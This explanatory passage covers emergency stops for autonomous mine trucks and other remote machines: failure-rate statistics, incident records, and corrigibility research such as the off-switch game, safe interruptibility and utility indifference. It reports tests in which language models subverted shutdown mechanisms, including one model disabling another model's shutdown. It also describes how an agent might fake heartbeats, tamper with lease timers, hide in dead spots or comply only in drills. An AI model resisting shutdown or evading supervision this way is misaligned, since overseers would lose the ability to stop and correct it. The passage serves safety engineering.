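Suppose a stop fails with probability p each time someone needs it, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

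p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a stop works in all n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A stop with a failure rate above the bound would have less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. The approximation works well for more than about 30 trials.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on failures per demand |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 100 | 3% |
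| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |

The first row matches the twelve trials of the Siemens humanoid, and the last row matches the 5,000 trials of the Athena robot's radio stop. A single failure in 1,000 trials raises the bound from 0.3% to about 0.47%. If the team then changes the design to fix the fault, it can't simply add new trials to the earlier count, because the earlier trials tested a different stop.

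The calculation also assumes independent trials, and a thousand trials at one site on one day are not independent, because they share weather, radio conditions, software and brakes. Suppose the stop fails only in heavy rain, which falls on one day in 20. A team that runs all its trials on one randomly chosen day has a 95% chance of missing the fault, whether it runs ten trials or a thousand. If it spreads the thousand trials over 20 random days, the chance of missing the fault falls to 36%, and over 60 days to 5%. For this fault, n in the calculation is therefore the number of days tested. Spreading trials over different sites and trucks helps in the same way, although 20 trucks running the same software share its faults.

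Even perfectly independent trials cannot establish the failure rates that the integrity levels for emergency stops require. To show with 95% confidence that a system has less than one dangerous failure per million hours, a mine would need three million hours without one, which would take a fleet of 20 trucks running continuously 17 years. Engineers instead calculate such rates from the design and the known failure rates of its parts. Testing is better at finding what the calculation leaves out, such as a swapped wire or a timeout set to 20 seconds instead of 2. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues caution that testing can reveal flaws in software but cannot prove that there are none.

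### How often to repeat the test

If a wire breaks in a stop circuit that must stay closed for the truck to run, the truck halts and someone repairs the wire. A relay that has welded shut is more dangerous because the truck still drives normally, so the fault stays hidden until a test or an emergency. Engineers call a test for such hidden faults a proof test.

Let λ be the rate of dangerous hidden faults per hour and T the number of hours between tests. The chance that a fault appears between two tests is about λT. It is equally likely to appear early or late in the interval, so on average it stays hidden for half of it. The chance that the stop is dead at a random moment is therefore about:

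λT/2

The table uses a rate of 10⁻⁵ hidden faults per hour, or one in about 11 years. It assumes that each test finds every hidden fault and that the mine repairs any faults before using the truck again.

| Test interval | Chance that one truck's stop is dead when needed | Chance that at least one of 20 trucks has a dead stop |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.012% | 0.24% |
| Weekly | 0.084% | 1.7% |
| Monthly | 0.36% | 7% |
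| Yearly | About 4% | Nearly 60% |

A daily test that takes three minutes costs a fleet of 20 trucks one hour of work in total, so it is cheap for the protection it gives. But a quick test may not exercise the whole stop. Suppose the daily test finds 90% of hidden faults, and the other 10%, perhaps in the timer or the backup brake, come to light only at a yearly overhaul. The chance of a dead stop is then:

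0.9 × 0.012% + 0.1 × 4.4% = 0.45%

Testing the stop only with a daily button press is worse than running a complete test once a month. The mine could keep the daily button press and add a weekly test in which it switches off the communications link.

Ordinary dropouts can serve as some of these tests. Each time a truck stops after losing its link, the stop shows that the timer and brakes worked that time. If the mine's operators log the time and distance of every stop, they can also detect the brakes weakening before they fail. Deliberate tests are more necessary for a truck that never loses its link than for one that loses it every day.

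### What incident records show

The best-known figures come from BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine, where haul truck incidents fell by more than 90% as driverless trucks replaced those with drivers. Pascoe's thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), compared the causes of incidents with the experiences of people who worked around the trucks. The later paper by Pascoe and colleagues gives the counts without naming the mine. Of 998 incidents in the financial years 2014 to 2018, 566 involved trucks with drivers and 432 involved driverless ones.

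The 91% fall may be real, but it is weak evidence of how much safer driverless trucks are. The annual rates were 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51 incidents per million hours, so nearly all of the fall came in the last year. Over the whole period, the rate was 866 for driverless trucks and 968 for trucks with drivers, a difference of 11%. Switching to driverless trucks at those rates could not produce a 91% fall. The paper also gives an overall average of 921, which is higher than the rate for any single year. That is impossible if the figures use the same incidents and hours.

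The counts by type of incident are more informative. Drivers suffered 136 injuries in or on their trucks, often to the back, shoulder or neck, while technicians suffered three injuries attending to driverless ones. Taking the driver out of a jolting cab prevents such injuries however well the truck stops. Among the driverless trucks, 190 incidents were lane breaches, and another 135 involved the detection of a possible collision with another machine. Pascoe and colleagues also sorted the 432 incidents by hazard:

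| Hazard | Driverless incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wet or slippery road | 116 | 27% |
| Clean-up machine near the excavator | 66 | 15% |
| Rock or earth bank detected on the road | 47 | 11% |
| Loss of communications | 38 | 9% |
| Other large vehicle on the haul road | 29 | 7% |
| All others | 136 | 31% |

None of these figures gives the chance that a stop will fail when someone needs it. To calculate that, a mine would have to count both the stop commands it sent and the ones that failed. Hours driven can't replace the count of commands, because one truck might receive a single stop command in 1,000 hours and another might receive 50.

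The way staff file incidents also affects the totals. When Pascoe searched the mine's database for health and safety incidents, some known truck incidents were missing. Staff had filed a significant portion of the driverless-truck incidents as "financial", perhaps because nobody was in the cab. Near misses are even more likely to go unrecorded. In Western Australia, a light vehicle passed within 10 metres of a driverless truck that had braked for it. The light vehicle's driver neither stopped nor reported the incident, which was discovered in replays.

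Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found only 53 summaries of driverless truck incidents that the Western Australian regulator had published for the whole state between January 2010 and May 2021, but Pascoe counted eight times as many incidents at one mine in five financial years. Most of those were probably too minor to report, but minor incidents may be the first sign that a stop is getting worse. Of the 53 published incidents, at least ten involved a loss of traction. In another 18, a vehicle with a driver had entered a driverless truck's path, and seven of those ended in a collision.

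Reporting duties differ too. Burns (2022) stresses in *Regulatory considerations for automation* that Australian mine safety law varies significantly from state to state. The NSW Resources Regulator lists a machine's failure to stop among the incidents mines must report. Its guideline cites a 2014 regulation, but the one now in force is New South Wales' *Work Health and Safety (Mines and Petroleum Sites) Regulation 2022* (2022). The Western Australian code describes near misses with oncoming vehicles only as "potentially reportable".

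Neither Pascoe nor Burgess-Limerick and colleagues had a common public database of failed stops to draw on. A mine that wants to compare its record with those of other mines should ask each regulator what data it collects, whether they include near misses, and whether anyone records successful stops.

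## What changes when the machine can reason about being stopped

The methods so far assume that the controller has no goal about whether it is stopped. A rock wall blocks all messages to a truck alike, and the truck's software does not choose roads behind rock walls to avoid being stopped. When the heartbeats cease, the dead-man timer runs out, and nothing on the truck tries to keep the truck moving. These failures are accidents, so engineers can estimate how often they happen and add a second relay.

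The assumption that stops fail only by accident may not hold for a controller that plans ahead. A mine might replace a truck's route planner with software that learns which choices move the most ore, or with an AI agent that works out how to carry out written instructions. Because a stopped truck moves no ore, software that can predict which of its actions make a stop more likely may start planning to avoid being stopped.

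### Corrigibility

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown and does not work against them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four minimum requirements:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least reports the fault.
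4. It preserves their ability to correct it and shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

A conventional haul truck meets the first two because its software cannot do anything else. Soares and colleagues point out that it is easy to make a simple agent shut down at the press of a button. This becomes difficult when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking people out of pressing it, or building another agent without a button.

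A machine that can predict being switched off may act to prevent it, even without a survival instinct. Suppose an inspection robot has the goal of photographing ten rooms and predicts that someone will switch it off after four. A plan that prevents the switch-off yields ten photographs instead of four, so software that ranks plans by the number of photographs will prefer it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it this way: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that takes time to achieve.

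Some formal arguments compare how many options each choice leaves open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an agent that can enter a room on its left or right, or shut down permanently. Only the rooms lead to further choices. If there are ten possible outcomes, including shutdown, and the agent's goal is equally likely to favour any of them, shutdown is the best choice only one time in ten.

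In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) disputes the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. He gives the example of someone who has learned not to steal and comes across an unattended albino snake. They will walk away even if they have never seen such a snake before, and listing more ways to misuse the snake hardly changes that. Similarly, an agent that has learned to respect requests may respect a new one. It may also have several goals, some of which favour shutting down when asked.

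These objections weaken the claim that nearly every capable agent will resist shutdown. A mine operator would still have to find out whether the particular agent it is about to install will comply with a shutdown command, because that depends on what the agent learned in training.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would have reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot in their game is considering an action and has three choices:

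- It can act at once, bypassing the human.
- It can tell the human what it intends and wait. The human then either allows the action or switches the robot off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know for certain whether the action would be. The human does know. Suppose that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1:

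- Acting alone is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
- Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because the human blocks the harmful case.

The robot therefore calculates a higher value for waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome from the action.

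The result depends on the human's judgement. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 9 − 11*e*, which falls below 7 once the human is wrong more than about 18% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a more refined model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their example, a car driving a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

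Whether a robot keeps its off switch also depends on how uncertain it is about what the human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is not fully rational, a robot that is certain what the human wants will not keep its off switch. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too uncertain keeps deferring to the human and becomes too inefficient to be useful.

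Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty may not make an agent correctable. They imagine an agent whose programmers told it to maximise people's internal satisfaction and left it to find out what provides that. The agent is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better, but not about the mistaken goal, so it resists when its programmers try to stop it drugging people. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot's goal really is the human's benefit, which is the hardest part for designers to ensure.

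### Adding an unreliable link

In the off-switch game, the human's answer always arrives. The following extension drops that assumption. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. Let *q* be the probability that the robot's question and the human's answer both get through.

If silence means stop, waiting is worth 9*q*, because the robot gets 9 on average when the link works and 0 when it doesn't. Acting alone is still worth 7, so the robot prefers to act alone when *q* is below 7/9, or about 0.78.

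If silence means continue, waiting is worth 9*q* + 7(1 − *q*), or 7 + 2*q*. This is never less than 7, so the robot has no reason to bypass the human. But the human can't stop the robot when the link is down. If the link works half the time, the harmful action goes ahead in 5% of all cases.

The threshold for acting alone depends on how confident the robot is:

| Chance that the action is harmful | Value of acting alone | Value of waiting, if silence means stop | Robot prefers to act alone when *q* is below |
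|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9*q* | 0.98 |
| 10% | 7 | 9*q* | 0.78 |
| 30% | 1 | 7*q* | 0.14 |

If a robot is 99% confident in its decision, waiting for its supervisor is worthwhile only when the communications link is almost perfect. This is a problem because a robot can be very confident and wrong, which is when a supervisor most needs to stop it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish a human's decision to switch the robot off, which is evidence that the action was bad, from a random event such as a lightning strike, which can happen during good and bad actions alike. A dropout is like the lightning strike. On equipment where pressing stop only silences the transmitter, the robot cannot tell a deliberate stop from a dropout. If the supervisor stops 10% of actions and the link works 99% of the time, about 91% of the robot's stops are deliberate. If the link works half the time,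 only 9% are, and the robot has little reason to treat a stop as evidence of a mistake.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, find a reason to act alone even when the link is perfect. In their example, a person wants an assistant program to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

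| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code at once and waits only when it has modern code, the person knows that any request concerns modern code, and the average rises to 1.75. Under the best joint plan, the assistant acts without asking the person half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and both have the same goal.

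In the unreliable-link model, a machine has reason to act alone because the answer may never come. In Garber and colleagues' model, the reason is that the person answers without knowing everything the assistant knows, though the answer always comes. A supervisor talking to an underwater vehicle by sound has both problems, since messages get lost and those that arrive contain only a few numbers.

Garber and colleagues show that if the assistant can report everything it has observed, always waiting is again an optimal plan. More communication does not always help, however. In one game they construct, letting the assistant send just one more kind of message changes its best plan from always waiting to almost never waiting. Their model does not penalize the assistant for asking, but asking over a slow link takes time, which gives the machine another reason not to ask.

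### Incentives that a timer creates

So far, the robot has counted any harm to the human as a loss. A different agent might ignore the harm, perhaps because its training rewarded every load delivered and deducted nothing for damage. This agent would value the action at +10 every time, while the supervisor would still stop the action in one case out of ten.

| | Agent that counts the harm | Agent that ignores the harm |
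|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | 7 | 10 |
| Waits, and silence means stop | 9*q* | 9*q* |
| Waits, and silence means continue | 7 + 2*q* | 10 − *q* |

When silence means stop, both agents lose by silence, so both have an incentive to keep the timer from expiring. They can do this harmlessly, for example by staying in coverage, reporting a faulty antenna or asking for an early renewal. But they could also produce the heartbeat themselves or tamper with the clock, which amounts to acting alone. The agent that ignores the harm prefers acting alone however good the link is. The agent that counts the harm also prefers it when the link is poor (*q* below 0.78), so a good motive is not enough to protect the timer there.

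When silence means continue, the two agents have different incentives. The value for the agent that counts the harm rises with *q*, so it benefits from contact. The other agent's value falls from 10 with no link to 9 with a perfect one, so it may avoid contact, for example by choosing a route behind a hill. Each such choice could look like an ordinary decision about terrain.

A lease gives an agent an incentive to hide from orders and an incentive to tamper with the timer. An agent that renews a 10-minute lease every minute and expects an unwelcome order could drive out of range and keep working for at least nine minutes. Shortening the lease to two minutes would cut that to between one and two minutes. But brief dropouts would then stop the truck more often, which would strengthen the incentive to tamper. Better coverage weakens both incentives because it leaves fewer places to hide and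 causes fewer needless stops.

Operators can check their logs for signs that a machine is avoiding supervision. If a truck's routes should put it out of contact 4% of the time and it is silent for 9%, the difference needs an explanation. Silences that cluster just before actions the supervisor usually refuses would be more worrying. Radio faults could cause the extra silence, but there is no reason to expect them to coincide with those actions.

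### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

A machine can learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns the robot 0.5 on average, less than it earns for sorting, and it learns to stay indoors even though nobody intended to teach it that.

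The remedy is to have the robot learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether this works depends on how the robot updates its estimates. Q-learning values each step by the best action available next, even if an interruption forces the robot to do something else, so the robot still values the trip outside at 1. Sarsa, another common method, uses the action the robot actually takes next, so interruptions lower its estimate. Sarsa becomes safe to interrupt if its update instead uses the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

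The proofs require the robot to keep exploring, so early in training it must sometimes ignore the button. Under one exploration schedule that satisfies the proof, with its constant set to 1, a robot still ignores the button 10% of the time in a situation it has met 100 times, and 1% of the time after 10,000 encounters. A mine could accept that in a simulator, but not from a 400-tonne truck with a mechanic nearby.

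Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have given the robot the right reward, and they leave open whether every learning method can be made safe to interrupt. They are unsure about policy search, for example, which adjusts behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers generally use methods of this kind to train language models by reinforcement learning.

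Timers raise a further problem because the machine can predict the interruption at the end of its lease. A truck that plans as if nobody will stop it could be halfway up a ramp when its lease runs out. Ideally, the truck would reach a bay first, without trying to extend the lease. Orseau and Armstrong say that scheduled interruptions, where the agent should prepare but not resist, may require a completely different solution.

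### Making shutdown worth the same as carrying on

Another approach is to reward the agent for shutting down, but the reward has to exactly match what carrying on is worth to the agent. If carrying on is worth 7 and the reward is 3, the agent gains 4 by preventing the shutdown. If the reward is 12, the agent gains 5 by causing the shutdown, perhaps by behaving badly enough that someone presses the button.

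Soares and colleagues examine a correction that keeps the two values equal as circumstances change. It adds 4 to the payment in the first case and subtracts 5 in the second, so the agent expects 7 whether or not anyone presses the button. They prove that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it would not give up any value just to change the chance of a press.

The same indifference means that the agent won't give up anything to keep its shutdown working either. If it writes software for a set of heavy machines, it won't accept even a slight delay to make them obey the stop command. On a remote vehicle, such an agent would have no reason to use battery power to repair the receiver that its stop depends on, so it would fail the third requirement of corrigibility.

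The correction can also give the agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown. If the agent gets 10 when a coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails, watching the toss is worth 5. The agent can instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. It then carries on only when the coin lands heads, so carrying on is worth 10. The correction gives the agent the same amount for being shut down, so the plan with the arm is worth 10 overall. A survey vehicle working on this principle might abort its mission whenever the results were disappointing.

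Soares and colleagues presented these failures as open problems. Ten years later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still reported little progress on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

### Thornley's proposal: no preference for a longer run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers carrying on to being shut down will reliably interfere with its shutdown button. One condition is that the agent doesn't care about the interference itself, only about what follows from it. Thorstad describes the agent's choice as leaving the button alone, making a press less likely or making one more likely. Suppose the agent values carrying on at 10 and being shut down at 4. If the chance of a press is 50%, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 7. Interfering to cut that chance to 10% raises the expected value to 9.4.

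Thornley proposes removing the preference that causes this result. The agent would have preferences only between trajectories (complete courses of events) of the same length. It would rather deliver twelve loads in an hour than ten, but it would have no preference between working for one hour and working for three. It would then have no reason to resist or seek a shutdown.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others tested a version of this in 2026. According to Thorstad, they trained agents to collect coins in small simulated grids, where pressing a button made the run longer. The training rewarded agents for collecting as many coins as possible in the time they had, and for choosing at random between the available run lengths. The team measured randomness in bits, so an agent that picks each of two lengths half the time scores 1, the maximum, and one that picks the longer run 90% of the time scores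 about 0.47. The trained agents came close to the best possible results for both coin collection and randomness.

Thorstad objects that this makes the agents perform worse, a loss known as a "safety tax". If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields ten, an ordinary agent chooses the long run. An agent that chooses at random averages 5.5 coins, yet it still gets the maximum score for usefulness because it collects as many coins as possible within each run length. Making the long run more rewarding increases the loss without changing the agent's behaviour. Thorstad thinks this kind of loss is worth accepting only if agents really are hard to shut down.

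For remote machines, the drawback may be smaller than the example implies. If a farmer decides how long a tractor works and grants it a lease for that time, the tractor does not need a preference about how long it runs. Lacking that preference would be a real drawback in tasks where the machine has to manage its own endurance, such as getting an underwater vehicle home before its battery runs out. A task involving coins in a grid is also very different from operating a vehicle under ice.

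Thorstad prefers to rely on what an agent does when someone asks it to stop. A dog that has picked up something disgusting would rather eat it, but drops it when its owner says so. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes could treat an urgent request as a sign that carrying on might be disastrous. This works only if the request arrives. If a rock wall blocks it, the agent carries on with its original plan, unless it treats silence as a request to stop.

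### Stop hardware the agent cannot alter

The remaining remedy works regardless of what the agent prefers. A separate unit with its own clock can hold the drive relay closed only while it receives valid heartbeats. NASA's Safeguard unit is also separate, enforcing a drone's boundary independently of the autopilot. If the agent has no electrical path to the relay and does not hold the key that authenticates the heartbeats, it can't keep the relay closed by itself.

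Soares and colleagues would rather remove a system's incentive to resist its creators than rely on restraining it. They compare restraint to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They consider it unwise to build a system that has reasons to resist and merely lacks the means, because an agent smarter than its designers might find a way around limits that looked solid.

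Removing it would be better, but the remedies above show that nobody yet knows how to do so reliably. Meanwhile, a relay works whether or not the agent is corrigible, and it also protects against ordinary software crashes. The objection still helps identify gaps in the relay's protection. The agent may be able to influence the readings the unit relies on or persuade a supervisor to keep renewing the lease, and it may control other machines that the relay does not stop.

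Stopping is also harder when reaching the safe state takes skill. Opening a relay is enough to stop a conveyor, but a walking robot has to balance, and the loaded truck on the ramp should drive to its bay, so stopping well takes software that can steer and brake. If that software is the agent itself, the stop again depends on the agent's cooperation. Designers therefore need a second, simpler controller that can take over the steering and brakes and complete the fallback without the agent. An underwater vehicle's drop weight avoids this problem in open water because it needs only gravity.

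### What tests have found

In February 2026, Palisade Research's *Technical Report* described a test in which a language model controlled a robot dog on patrol. When the model saw a person press the dog's shutdown button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, doing so in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With so few physical trials, the true rate for the physical set-up could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it in simulation.

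*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that some language models subverted a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. The results come from more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models.

Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explain such behaviour. The models had a task to finish and an order to allow shutdown, and it was unclear which took priority. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the researchers clarified the instructions, even when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. In a small replication by BlueDot, one model's resistance fell from about 15% of 100 runs to none, which is still compatible with a rate of up to 3%.

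Thorstad adds that the models in Schlatter and colleagues' study were not doing anything that could cause significant harm, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model would resist shutdown when continuing would be catastrophic. Most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came from a single model.

Ambiguity may not explain every case. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments by researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models protected other models from shutdown. Song, one of the researchers, said the prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task. Gemini 3 Flash still disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had a history of good interactions.

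If the DeepMind researchers are right, the tests are weak evidence that models value their own survival. Whether they do matters less to someone standing in front of a tractor, because instructions to finish the field before the rain and to stop when asked can conflict on any farm. When the link is down, nobody can tell the machine which comes first. Clear instructions before the machine sets out take little effort and evidently help, but it still needs a timer that works when the instructions fail.

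The rule that *n* successful stops put the failure rate below about 3/*n* assumes that a drill and a real emergency look the same to the machine. An agent that can tell them apart might stop in every drill and still resist in an emergency, so a clean test record proves less about it. Unannounced tests during ordinary work reduce this risk, but only to the extent that the agent cannot recognise them.

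### Writing a rule on accepting shutdown

A developer can give its models a general rule that shutdown comes before the task, so that the priority does not depend on each operator's instructions. This would address the ambiguity that the DeepMind researchers identified. Whether a model follows the rule depends on how well the training works, and some models in the tests above ignored explicit instructions.

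A rule about obeying stop commands does not help when a truck is behind a rock wall and the command never arrives. For remote machines, the rule would also have to cover lost contact. It could require an agent to treat an expired lease as an order to stop, to leave renewals to the operator, and not to seek or avoid dead spots to affect whether anyone can reach it.

Under that rule, the agent would sometimes have to act against its own estimate. In the earlier example, an agent whose link works half the time expects 4.5 from waiting and 7 from acting alone. The rule still requires it to wait, because the supervisor cannot check from a distance whether its estimate of 7 is right.
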